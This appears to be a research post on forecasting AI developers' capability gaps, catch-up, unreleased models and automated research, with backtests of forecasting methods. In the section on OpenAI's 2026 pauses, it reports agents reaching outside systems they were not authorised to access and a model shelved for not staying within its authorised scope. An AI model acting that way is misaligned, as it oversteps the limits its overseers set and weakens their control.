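For AI developers, step 2 becomes

Dᵢ(t + 1) = cᵢ + (Dᵢ(t) − cᵢ) × e^(−κ) + uᵢ

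where cᵢ is the level at which the deviation settles and κ is the yearly rate at which it gets there. If two developers have the same cᵢ, the gap between them closes towards zero. With κ at 0.5, a gap of 8 points is expected to be 8 × e^(−0.5) = 4.9 after a year and 2.9 after two. If the lasting gap is 3 points, the 8-point gap falls only to 6.0 in the first year.

The mortality model shrinks deviations towards a common average, so the leader slows down while the follower speeds up. Narrowing an 8-point gap to 4.9 this way lowers the leader's forecast by 1.6 points. This fits AI badly, because a rival that learns from the leader doesn't make the leader worse. To forecast the frontier, it is better to leave the leader's growth unchanged and let followers narrow the gap. The gap follows the same formula either way.

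### What a steady lag reveals about diffusion

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives that formula from a model of two rival countries developing AI. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If research speeds are constant, the gap moves towards

resting gap = (leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ diffusion rate

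The gap between the leader and the follower settles at zero only if the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's progress. Otherwise, it settles at the size where diffusion speeds up the follower just enough to match the leader's pace.

So we can infer little about how fast ideas spread from a lag that has stayed constant. A follower that stays 7 points behind a leader gaining 14 points a year must also gain 14 points a year. If diffusion closes gaps at a rate of 0.5 a year, it supplies 3.5 of those points and the follower's own research supplies 10.5. Gan's scenario has a faster rate of 10.6% a month, or about 1.3 a year, at which diffusion would supply about 9 points and the follower's own research 5. Both cases produce the same six-month lag, but if the leader accelerates to 18 points a year, the gap grows to 15 points at the slower diffusion rate and to about 10 at the faster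 one.

Gan chose the 10.6% so that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. He took the six and twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Because the 10.6% is not a measurement, it is useful only as an upper case for a sensitivity test.

### Evidence that gaps have narrowed

Arena ratings provide the best direct evidence on catch-up between developers. Raman and colleagues used ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. For the 12 developers with enough releases, they compared the improvement at each new release with the developer's distance from the best rival in that category before the release. Each additional 10 rating points of distance was associated with 4.8 points more improvement (standard error about 1.2), and the relation was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

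That 48% applies to one release in one category, so it is not a yearly closing rate. Because the regression also removes each developer's average performance in each category, it measures movement towards the developer's usual position there, which may still be well behind the leader. Some strengths and weaknesses did last, as 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category kept the same sign in every quarter. Chance can also produce apparent catch-up, because a higher score tends to follow an unluckily low one. Raman and colleagues tested for this and concluded that noise alone does not explain the result.

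They also measured how far lower-ranked models trailed the top-rated one. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap fell by 53% for the 10th-ranked model, 61% for the 20th and 66% for the 50th. If the gaps closed at a constant proportional rate over those 26 months, the yearly rates would be 0.35, 0.43 and 0.50, so a κ of 0.5 is at the high end of what these data support.

Even these rates probably overstate how fast any one developer catches up. The 10th-ranked model in 2026 may come from a different developer than the 10th-ranked model in 2024, and the number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. With more good models, 10th place moves closer to first even if every established developer keeps its lag. Users may also find it harder to tell two answers apart once both are good, which would narrow the rating gap.

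Two developers' scores can converge just because the test has a maximum score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how a leading model reaches the top of such a test first and a weaker model follows, so the difference in their scores eventually disappears. Suppose one developer stays 7 ECI points ahead of another, and scores 50% to its rival's 18% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. A year later, after both gain 14 ECI points, the scores are 95% and 82%. The gap has shrunk from 32 percentage points to 13, although the lag is still six months.

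The same paper finds sparse and mixed evidence on whether open models are catching up with proprietary ones. The lags calculated earlier for Chinese developers fit that description, since they grew in 2025 and shrank in 2026. Their median was five months, which looks more like a lasting gap than one closing to zero.

### Reasons for gaps to close or widen

Publication, distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) and hiring carry knowledge from leaders to followers. They can only transfer what the leader already has, so they help a follower less as it gets closer and can't put it ahead. To overtake the leader, a follower needs better research, more compute or luck.

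Diffusion has been strong enough to greatly reduce the compute needed to reach older levels of capability. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on their benchmark fell about 50-fold among major developers. But they attribute slightly more of this drop to developers' private advantages than to shared progress, and they conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

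Diminishing returns can also help followers, and Raman and colleagues base their theory of convergence partly on them. They narrow the gap only when the follower's compute grows by a larger multiple than the leader's. Equal additions meet this condition. One more unit of compute adds 2.8 points for a developer that has one unit but only 0.9 for a developer that has four, so the gap narrows by 1.9 points. But developers' budgets grow by multiples, not by equal amounts. If both developers double their compute, the gap stays the same, and if the larger one grows by a larger multiple, the gap widens.

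Money can push the other way, because a better model attracts customers whose payments and usage data help improve the next one. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models this loop for two rival economies after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. One variable is the gap in technology, and another is the gap in how widely each side uses it. Each gap tends to close by itself but also feeds the other. When neither side is short of hardware, the gaps close only if

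closing rate of technology × closing rate of use > effect of use on technology × effect of technology on use

If both closing rates are 0.3 a year, their product is 0.09. The leader's advantage fades if the feedback effects are 0.2 each, because their product, 0.04, is less than 0.09. If the effects are 0.4 each, their product is 0.16, which is more than 0.09, so the advantage grows even without a sudden takeoff in AI research.

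Sytsma's simulations produce both outcomes, but how often each occurs depends on assumed ranges. The closing rates have maximums of 0.30 and 0.36, whose product is 0.11, while each feedback effect can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a simulation draws the two effects evenly from that range, at most 35% of the pairs allow the gaps to close. The model is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for estimating the odds of dominance. Applying it to companies within one economy also assumes that a company's current customers affect how many chips it can buy later. That link is weaker because companies can raise money from investors before they earn it.

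A developer whose compute grows faster can keep a lead even while its rivals catch up through diffusion. Anthropic's faster growth in compute adds 1.2 points a year relative to OpenAI, which would accumulate to 6 points in five years without diffusion. If diffusion closes gaps at a rate of 0.5 a year, the advantage levels off at 1.2 ÷ 0.5, or 2.3 points using unrounded inputs. That is about two months of progress.

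### How catch-up changes the odds

The next table gives the chance that a developer is still ahead of one rival after a year. The catch-up column assumes that the gap closes towards zero at a rate of 0.5 a year, with the same errors as before.

| Lead today | Joint model, no catch-up | All errors independent, no catch-up | Joint model with catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 66% | 61% | 60% |
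| 5 points | 85% | 75% | 74% |
| 7 points | 93% | 83% | 81% |

Wrongly assuming independence lowers the leader's chances about as much as assuming catch-up does, so a forecaster who ignores both shared errors and catch-up can still get a reasonable-looking answer. Such a forecaster gives a 7-point leader an 83% chance, close to the 81% from a joint model with strong catch-up, but expects the gap to be 7 points rather than 4.2.

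Some catch-up is the more plausible assumption for developers that use similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The record of Chinese developers fits a lasting gap of several months better than full convergence.

### Sensitivity when data are few

Many of the model's numbers rest on little evidence. The index contains only one clear change in the common growth rate, and each developer's record has four to ten releases. In the next table, one standard deviation changes at a time while the others stay at 4 for common growth, 3 for each developer and 1.5 for each release.

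| Change | Error in a level | Error in a gap | Chance that a 2-point leader stays ahead of one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.7 | 66% |
| Common growth 2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 66% |
| Common growth 8 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 66% |
| Developer 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Developer 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 61% |
| Release 3 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 63% |

Uncertainty about common growth does not affect the odds of leading, so a forecaster can have a sound view of who will be ahead with little idea how capable the leader will be. The ranking depends most on the developer error. Observing eight developers for about two years gives some information about that error, but their results are not independent, because any change in the leader's score changes every other developer's gap to the leader.

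The catch-up rate is even harder to estimate. Over two years, an 8-point gap is expected to stay at 8 points without catch-up and shrink to 2.9 points with κ at 0.5. That 5.1-point difference is smaller than the chance variation in such a gap over the same period, about 6.4 points, so a forecaster could not tell which assumption was right by watching one pair of developers for two years.

With so little data, a single best-fitting version of the model would look far more precise than it is. Running several versions and weighting them by plausibility shows the uncertainty better. For example, giving equal weight to the versions with and without catch-up puts a 5-point leader's chance of staying ahead of one rival at 80%. If the forecast will inform a decision, the range between the two versions, 74% to 85%, matters as much as the average.

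## Pauses, unreleased models and automated research at single developers

The joint model uses the same spread of surprises for every developer, but some surprises have a known date and cause. For example, a company might pause training for a few weeks, or finish a model without releasing it, while its rivals continue as before. A forecaster who learns of such an event can adjust that developer's projected path without changing the others.

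### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its training twice in 2026, both times after AI agents had reached outside systems they were not supposed to access. On 18 August, Axios reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September, after another incident, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

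GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Epoch AI ranks it among the top two models on its index, but its announcement gives no score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but the smaller Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI apparently sold the smaller 6.1 model while holding back the larger one.

The pauses could have lowered OpenAI's index score by at most about 2.6 points. OpenAI's trend line stood at 165.2 on 1 September and rises by 14.1 points a year, so it reaches 168.2 on 17 November. A complete halt of two weeks would lower the score by 0.5 points. The September pause can have lasted at most 53 days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and a complete halt of that length would lower the score by 2.0 points. Both halts together would leave a score of about 165.6. The real loss was surely smaller, because OpenAI had to finish the new model in the meantime.

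A loss of 2.6 points is within the error on a single score, so the pauses would be hard to see even if Epoch had published a score. The ranking shows only that OpenAI kept improving, since GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September. That earlier score is little help in judging the August pause. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI was already assessing GPT-6 Astra's risks, so most of the model's training must have come before the pause.

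The shelved release probably shows more clearly in the scores than the pauses do. OpenAI went 75 days without a new flagship. Its trend line gives 167.6 for 1 November, but if GPT-6.1 Sol did not beat GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released score that day was still 166.

A pause and a withheld release need different treatment. Work that a developer didn't do during a pause is lost until it catches up. A withheld model's advances remain available inside the company, and the next release can include them. For a pause, a reasonable adjustment is

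points lost = yearly growth × length of pause in years × share of work stopped

The forecaster subtracts this loss from the developer's level and leaves its growth rate alone. Refitting the trend line instead can throw the forecast off by more than the pause set the developer back. Suppose a developer releases four models at even intervals over a year, and a pause lowers the last one's score by 2 points. A straight line fitted to all four then underestimates growth by 1.8 points a year, and the error grows with every year of the forecast.

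Google had a longer gap, with its best score staying flat from February to August 2026. At its own rate of growth, it would have gained about 6 points in that time. United Daily News reported that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. The later release of Gemini 3.7 Flash showed that Google's progress had not ended.

### What a developer has and what it has released

A developer's best internal model is usually ahead of its best released one. Suppose that it finishes a new model at regular intervals, needs a fixed delay to prepare each for release, and withholds each with probability w. On average its released models are then behind its internal ones by

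hidden lead in months = delay + interval × w ÷ (1 − w)

The last term is the time lost to withheld models. If w is 50%, the developer withholds one model, on average, for each one it releases. The next table assumes a two-month delay and a new model every two months.

| Chance of withholding | Hidden lead | Points hidden at 14 a year | Points hidden at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 months | 2.3 | 4.7 |
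| 25% | 2.7 months | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 4.0 months | 4.7 | 9.3 |

A developer can have a hidden lead of 4.7 points because it progresses at the usual pace and withholds half its models, or because it progresses twice as fast and releases them all. Outsiders who know only the size of the lead can't tell which. A change in release policy can also look like a change in the pace of research. If a developer goes from releasing everything to withholding half, and the effect builds up over six months, its released scores rise at only 9.3 points a year during that time, even though its research hasn't slowed.

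Anthropic provides the best evidence that hidden leads are large. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. By early November, Model 2 had been ready for at least three months. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. He suggests Model 2 may be too specialised for general sale, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors.

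Meanwhile, Anthropic's best public score rose from 162.5 in June to 164 in mid-September. At the frontier's usual pace, it would have risen almost 4 points in that time. The shortfall is within measurement error, but it is also what we would expect if a developer kept its newest work inside the company.

Developers are also unlikely to withhold models at random. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters as a result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If stronger models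 need more safeguards, w should rise with capability. In that case, leaders hide more progress than followers, and the published lags are too short. For example, if a leader hides four months of progress and a follower hides two, the true gap between them is two months longer than the gap between their released models.

To account for pauses and unreleased models, the joint model replaces the simple release dates of step 4 with two draws for each finished model, one for the delay and one for whether the developer withholds it. Some of these draws should be correlated across developers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for frontier developers to slow down. If all four companies waited an extra month before each release, the released frontier would be 1.2 points lower and the gaps between them would not change.

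### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unreleased models matter more if they help build their successors. The most detailed outside evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's data on training methods, training compute, code, and the benchmark scores of internal models. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

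METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

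METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae, METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. If that share applies to the increase to 1.9 times the old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its staff also disagreed among themselves, and they note that the estimate may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

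Part of the acceleration may also be a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and found that they had made the main advances without significant help from AI. If 4 of the past year's points were a one-off gain of this kind, and the earlier rate was 14 points a year, the lasting rate would be 1.6 times the earlier one instead of 1.9 times.

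The finding deserves substantial weight because METR saw data no other outsider has seen and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it does not justify doubling Anthropic's growth rate. With equal odds on growth of 14 and 27 points a year, the expected gain is about 20 points. This split also raises the one-year developer error for Anthropic from 3 points to about 7, making its position much less certain than any rival's.

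### Why the developers' own measures are not comparable

Anthropic and OpenAI both have figures on how much AI helps their research, but the figures describe different things.

| Measure | Developer | Latest figure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth on Anthropic's own index | Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Results on benchmarks |
| Code merged per contributor | Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | One intermediate product |
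| Informal staff polls | Anthropic | 12 times as productive | Opinions about individual work |
| Researchers' spending on coding agents | OpenAI | Doubling about every month | An input, valued at list prices |
| Self-improvement rating | OpenAI | "High" | Whether a model passes a threshold |

The spending figure comes from Epoch AI. Spending that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so it isn't a measure of research speed. Spending can rise because researchers delegate more work, use more expensive models, or let agents try more things that fail.

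Converting Anthropic's code figure into research speed takes further assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. More output per researcher also doesn't speed up the company's research by the same factor, because experiments still take computing time.

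The staff polls and METR's estimate need not conflict. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR also treats the polls as very weak evidence.

*My picture of the present in AI* applies similar reasoning to early 2026. It puts the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6 times, but the speed-up in overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is one part of research labour and progress also depends on compute and data. It includes a guess that Google DeepMind's gain was much lower, unless its staff were using Anthropic's models.

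A fairer comparison would apply the same test to each developer's scores on the same index. The best score among OpenAI's released models rose by 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or 1.3 times as fast. This ratio isn't comparable to Anthropic's 1.9, which includes unreleased models and uses a different index. The scores are also uncertain enough that OpenAI may not have accelerated.

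### When an advantage feeds on itself

In the joint model with catch-up, a gap between two developers closes at a yearly rate κ. Automated research works against this if a better model makes its developer's research faster. Over a short time,

yearly change in the gap = (f − κ) × gap

where f is the extra growth, in points a year, that each point of lead brings. If f is smaller than κ, the gap closes, and if it is larger, the gap widens at an increasing rate.

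Suppose both developers would otherwise gain 14 points a year, κ is 0.5, and the leader starts 7 points ahead. If each point of lead makes research 2% faster, f is 14 × 0.02 = 0.28. The threshold is a speedup of about 3.6% per point, where f equals κ (14 × 0.036 ≈ 0.5). The percentages below are illustrative.

| Effect of each point of lead | f | Gap after one year | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
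| None | 0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Research 2% faster | 0.28 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Research 5% faster | 0.70 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| 5% more research labour, same compute | 0.35 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The last row shows how scarce compute can dampen the effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that progress depends on the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. If the same holds for research labour, which is an added assumption, 5% more labour speeds up progress by about 2.5%. With this smaller gain, the gap closes instead of widening. The leader could also buy more chips, but 10% more research compute would speed it up by only 5%.

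METR's estimate allows a very rough guess at f, which in this simple model is the yearly growth rate of the research pace due to better AI. If AI gave Anthropic almost no speed-up in October 2025 and a factor of 1.72 a year later, f is ln(1.72), or 0.54. That is only slightly above the κ of 0.5, which was itself at the high end of what the Arena data support. METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 give an f between 0.2 and 1.0, so the available evidence doesn't show whether the gaps will close or widen. Any help that AI already gave in 2025 would lower all of these estimates of f.

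When progress accelerates, the leader's advantage in capability can also grow while the follower stays the same number of months behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over that period, and the rise from 0.5 to 1 takes about 3 months. By the paper's equations, a follower that stays two months behind trails by 0.04 after six months and by 0.40 when the leader reaches 1. The scenario's inputs are assumptions, but the effect will appear whenever progress speeds up, so forecasters should specify whether they measure a gap in months or in capability.

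In the same scenario, differences in compute matter less than one might expect. A developer that halves the share of compute it gives to research finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this short partly because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing while it works more slowly.

### Whether rivals would catch up

Followers can buy some of the leader's advantage. Any customer, including other AI developers, can use GPT-6.2 Astra for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research. If those skills drive the speed-up from automated research, every developer gets much of it within months, and automated research belongs in the factor common to all developers. Reasoning models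 set a precedent by spreading rapidly among developers.

Another argument for rapid spread is that Anthropic seems worried about it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap for going faster. That implies that competitors could copy the methods if they knew them. But it also means that Anthropic is trying to prevent such copying, and other developers cannot use a model that it keeps to itself.

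Current AI may also be the easiest part of the research process to copy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as able to match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. As long as people choose the goals, a developer's lead depends partly on its staff, who can move to a rival.

I tentatively expect much of the gain to spread within a year and gaps to widen only modestly, because compute is scarce and the best public models are close to one another. We will not be able to test this with public scores soon. In the table above, the 5% cases with unlimited and fixed compute differ by 2.5 points after a year, while chance alone gives the gap an error of 4.7 points.

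Internal data from several developers would be far more informative, especially scores for unreleased models on a common index, the dates their training finished, and the compute each developer gives to research. With these, a forecaster could distinguish slower releases from slower progress, and check whether a rival's pace rises a few months after the leader's. Anthropic has taken a step towards this. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had access to Anthropic's internal systems since October and can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Similar access at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether the acceleration METR found is particular to Anthropic.

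## Testing forecasting methods on models they had not seen

The joint model has no track record, but forecasters can test its parts on past data. In a backtest, the forecaster withholds all data after a chosen date, fits a method to the rest, and scores its forecast against the withheld data. A close fit to known data doesn't show that a method forecasts well, because a flexible enough curve can fit any set of past scores.

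### Running a backtest on several developers

A backtest of six-month forecasts could go as follows.

1. Choose a cutoff, such as 1 March 2025, and remove all later models and scores.
2. Fit the method and forecast each developer's best score on 1 September 2025.
3. Compare the forecasts with the scores that the developers had on that date.
4. Move the cutoff forward by three months and repeat until the data run out.

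A joint forecast also covers developers with little data of their own. To test this, the forecaster leaves out one developer, fits the shared parts of the statistical model to the others, and predicts the omitted developer's later AI models from its first one alone. The fit must still exclude data from after the cutoff date, because the other developers' later models would show the common trend, including any break in it.

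Forecasts of developers' levels and of the gap between them need separate scores. Suppose a forecast puts one developer at 170 and another at 164. If they reach 174 and 168, the forecast is wrong by 4 points on each level but right about the gap. If they reach 172 and 162, it is wrong by only 2 points on each level but by 4 on the gap.

The method should also beat two simple rules. One is that the ranking will not change. The other is that every developer will improve at the frontier's rate, now about 14 points a year. The second rule also keeps the ranking the same, so a method that beats it only at predicting scores is no better at predicting who will lead.

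The frontier rule is crude but hard to beat consistently. Applied to Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it would have predicted a 14-point gain for Meta over the next year, but Meta gained almost 20. Applied to Google in February 2026, it would have predicted a gain of nearly 7 points by early August, but Google's best score had not changed by then. These errors were in opposite directions, so a forecasting model that corrected one could easily have made the other worse.

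### Scoring levels, intervals and probabilities

The usual measure of error for levels and gaps is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

Errors of 2, 2 and 8 points have an RMSE of 4.9. Their mean absolute error, the average of their sizes, is 4. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives the one large error more weight.

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. A test with few outcomes can't measure it well. If a forecaster's "90%" intervals contain only 70% of outcomes in the long run, there is still a 15% chance that at least nine out of ten outcomes in a test will fall inside them. Very wide intervals achieve high coverage, so the forecaster should report their width too.

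For probabilities, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives the leader a 0.66 chance of staying ahead and it does, the score is

(0.66 − 1)² = 0.12

A coin toss, meaning a forecast of 0.5, always scores 0.25. If the leader had fallen behind, the 0.66 forecast would have scored 0.44.

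One outcome is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who always says 0.66 and is right 66% of the time has an average score of 0.22, only slightly better than a coin toss. That score is a useful benchmark for forecasts about AI developers, because on 66% of past dates the leader was also in the lead three months later. A joint model would have needed an average score below 0.22 on that question to add anything, although nobody could have known the 66% figure in advance.

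Having eight developers does not provide eight independent tests. With the error sizes assumed for the joint model, any two developers' level errors after a year have a correlation of 0.59. For judging a method's average error, eight developers on one date are then worth

8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.59) ≈ 1.6 independent forecasts

More dates help more than more developers do, but two years of data contain only four six-month periods that do not overlap.

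### Tests from before reasoning models

The main tests of scaling-law methods date from 2024 and do not cover reasoning models. They are now mostly of historical interest, but they show which kinds of prediction were easy.

*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) used training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. When Owen extrapolated to ten times the compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a hard subset and 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average, which is a reason to forecast broad indices such as the ECI. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen also found that prediction is especially hard before scores on a benchmark begin to rise steeply, so progress is hard to forecast on a new test where every model scores near zero.

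Owen used one curve for all developers. Ruan and colleagues instead predicted a model's score on a difficult task from its scores on standard benchmarks. They fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then tested the curves on 30 larger models. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, abilities that earlier researchers had thought might appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grew. Standard benchmark scores predicted the larger models' results much better than training compute did.

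Ruan and colleagues separately tested forecasts for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks and accurately predicted those models' scores from much weaker models. But the held-out group was only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

Ruan and colleagues' best evidence comes from predictions they registered in May 2024, before the test models came out. By 1 September they had 20 new models to check, including Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with about 450 times the compute of Llama 2 7B. The curves still extrapolated well on the supposedly unpredictable tasks. On grade-school mathematics without step-by-step prompting, they describe the predictions as "a bit off", though better than predictions based on compute.

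Registration rules out adjusting the curves afterwards, but the forecasts did not cover when a capability would arrive. The method requires a model's scores on standard benchmarks, so somebody has to build and test the model first. It can predict how a new Llama model will do on an agent benchmark that nobody has run on it yet, but not how good a Llama model will be before Meta builds it.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth, which predicts the scores of larger models that a developer has not yet trained. They removed one model family at a time, gave Sloth only the smallest model of that family, and predicted the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks. To avoid leaks, they kept a family's instruction-tuned models out of the fitting data when they tested its base models, and they did not test Llama 2 if Llama 3 was in the data.

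Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, including Owen's single curve. One likely reason is that it estimates fewer parameters. With 30 families and three skills, it has 159, compared with 396 for a method that fits a separate constant for every family on every benchmark. On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth that gave all families the same efficiency did about as well, so knowing the developer did not always improve the forecasts.

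This test is close to the leave-one-developer-out test needed for a joint forecast, but it has no date cutoff, so the fitting data could include families released after the test family. It therefore shows that Sloth can predict a large model from a smaller one in the same family, but not that it can predict next year's models from this year's.

### Six methods compared by date

Pimpale and colleagues tested each method on models released after the ones it was fitted to. They took 38 models that had both Arena ratings and scores on six benchmarks, and divided them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The final comparison counted only frontier models, those with the best score up to that date.

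The six methods predict benchmark scores from either training compute or release date. Some predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve. Others first use a straight line to predict an intermediate measure, either the Arena rating or general capability as Ruan and colleagues had defined it, and then convert that into a benchmark score. The table gives each method's RMSE in percentage points.

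| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Overall, release date was a better predictor than compute, which is useful when compute is secret. Release date also reflects both progress in methods and growth in compute, at least while both continue at their usual pace.

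A backtest is necessary because a method can fit the data closely and still forecast poorly. Linear fits on compute and on release date each explained more than 91% of the variation in both intermediate measures among frontier models. But the worst method, which used compute to predict the Arena rating and then the rating to make the final forecast, had errors more than twice as large as the best method's. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance because there were so few frontier models.

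An error of 9.5 percentage points matters more on some benchmarks than on others. In the middle of ARC-AGI's score range, where scores rise quickly with capability, it corresponds to 1.8 ECI points, or about a month and a half of frontier progress. On WeirdML, where scores rise more slowly, it corresponds to 4.8 ECI points, or four months. Neither test was in the comparison, but the range suggests that even the better methods could not have ranked developers a few ECI points apart.

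### The predictions for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Arena ratings to predict agents' scores on three benchmarks. General capability had predicted scores slightly better than Arena ratings in the backtest, but they used the ratings because these were available for almost all public frontier models. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they chose Cybench, which tests cybersecurity, and RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning on a scale where 1 is the experts' baseline.

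The low forecast is for a simple agent, and the high forecast is for the best publicly reported agents, which get better tools, prompts written for the benchmark, or more attempts.

| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Expected date of strong performance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
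| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

Strong performance means 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and a score of 1 on RE-Bench. The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for the best agents, while the RE-Bench date is for simple agents. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, so the outcome was unlikely to fall outside it.

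The quality of the agent affected scores by more than the typical backtest error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. A forecast for this benchmark has to specify the kind of agent, and a comparison of two developers has to use the same kind for both.

SWE-bench Verified offers a rough check. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025. That model was among the strongest at coding in January 2026, so the high forecast was about 6 points too high. This is a good result for a forecast made 11 months ahead, since the backtest's typical error was 9.5 points over much shorter periods. Anthropic's figure does not test the low forecast, which assumed a simple agent limited to 50 messages.

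The forecast was too high, which is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, since they had fitted almost entirely to models without extended reasoning. Faults in the benchmark may explain part of the difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved everything properly would score only about 84%, whereas the S-shaped curve behind the forecast assumed a maximum of 100%.

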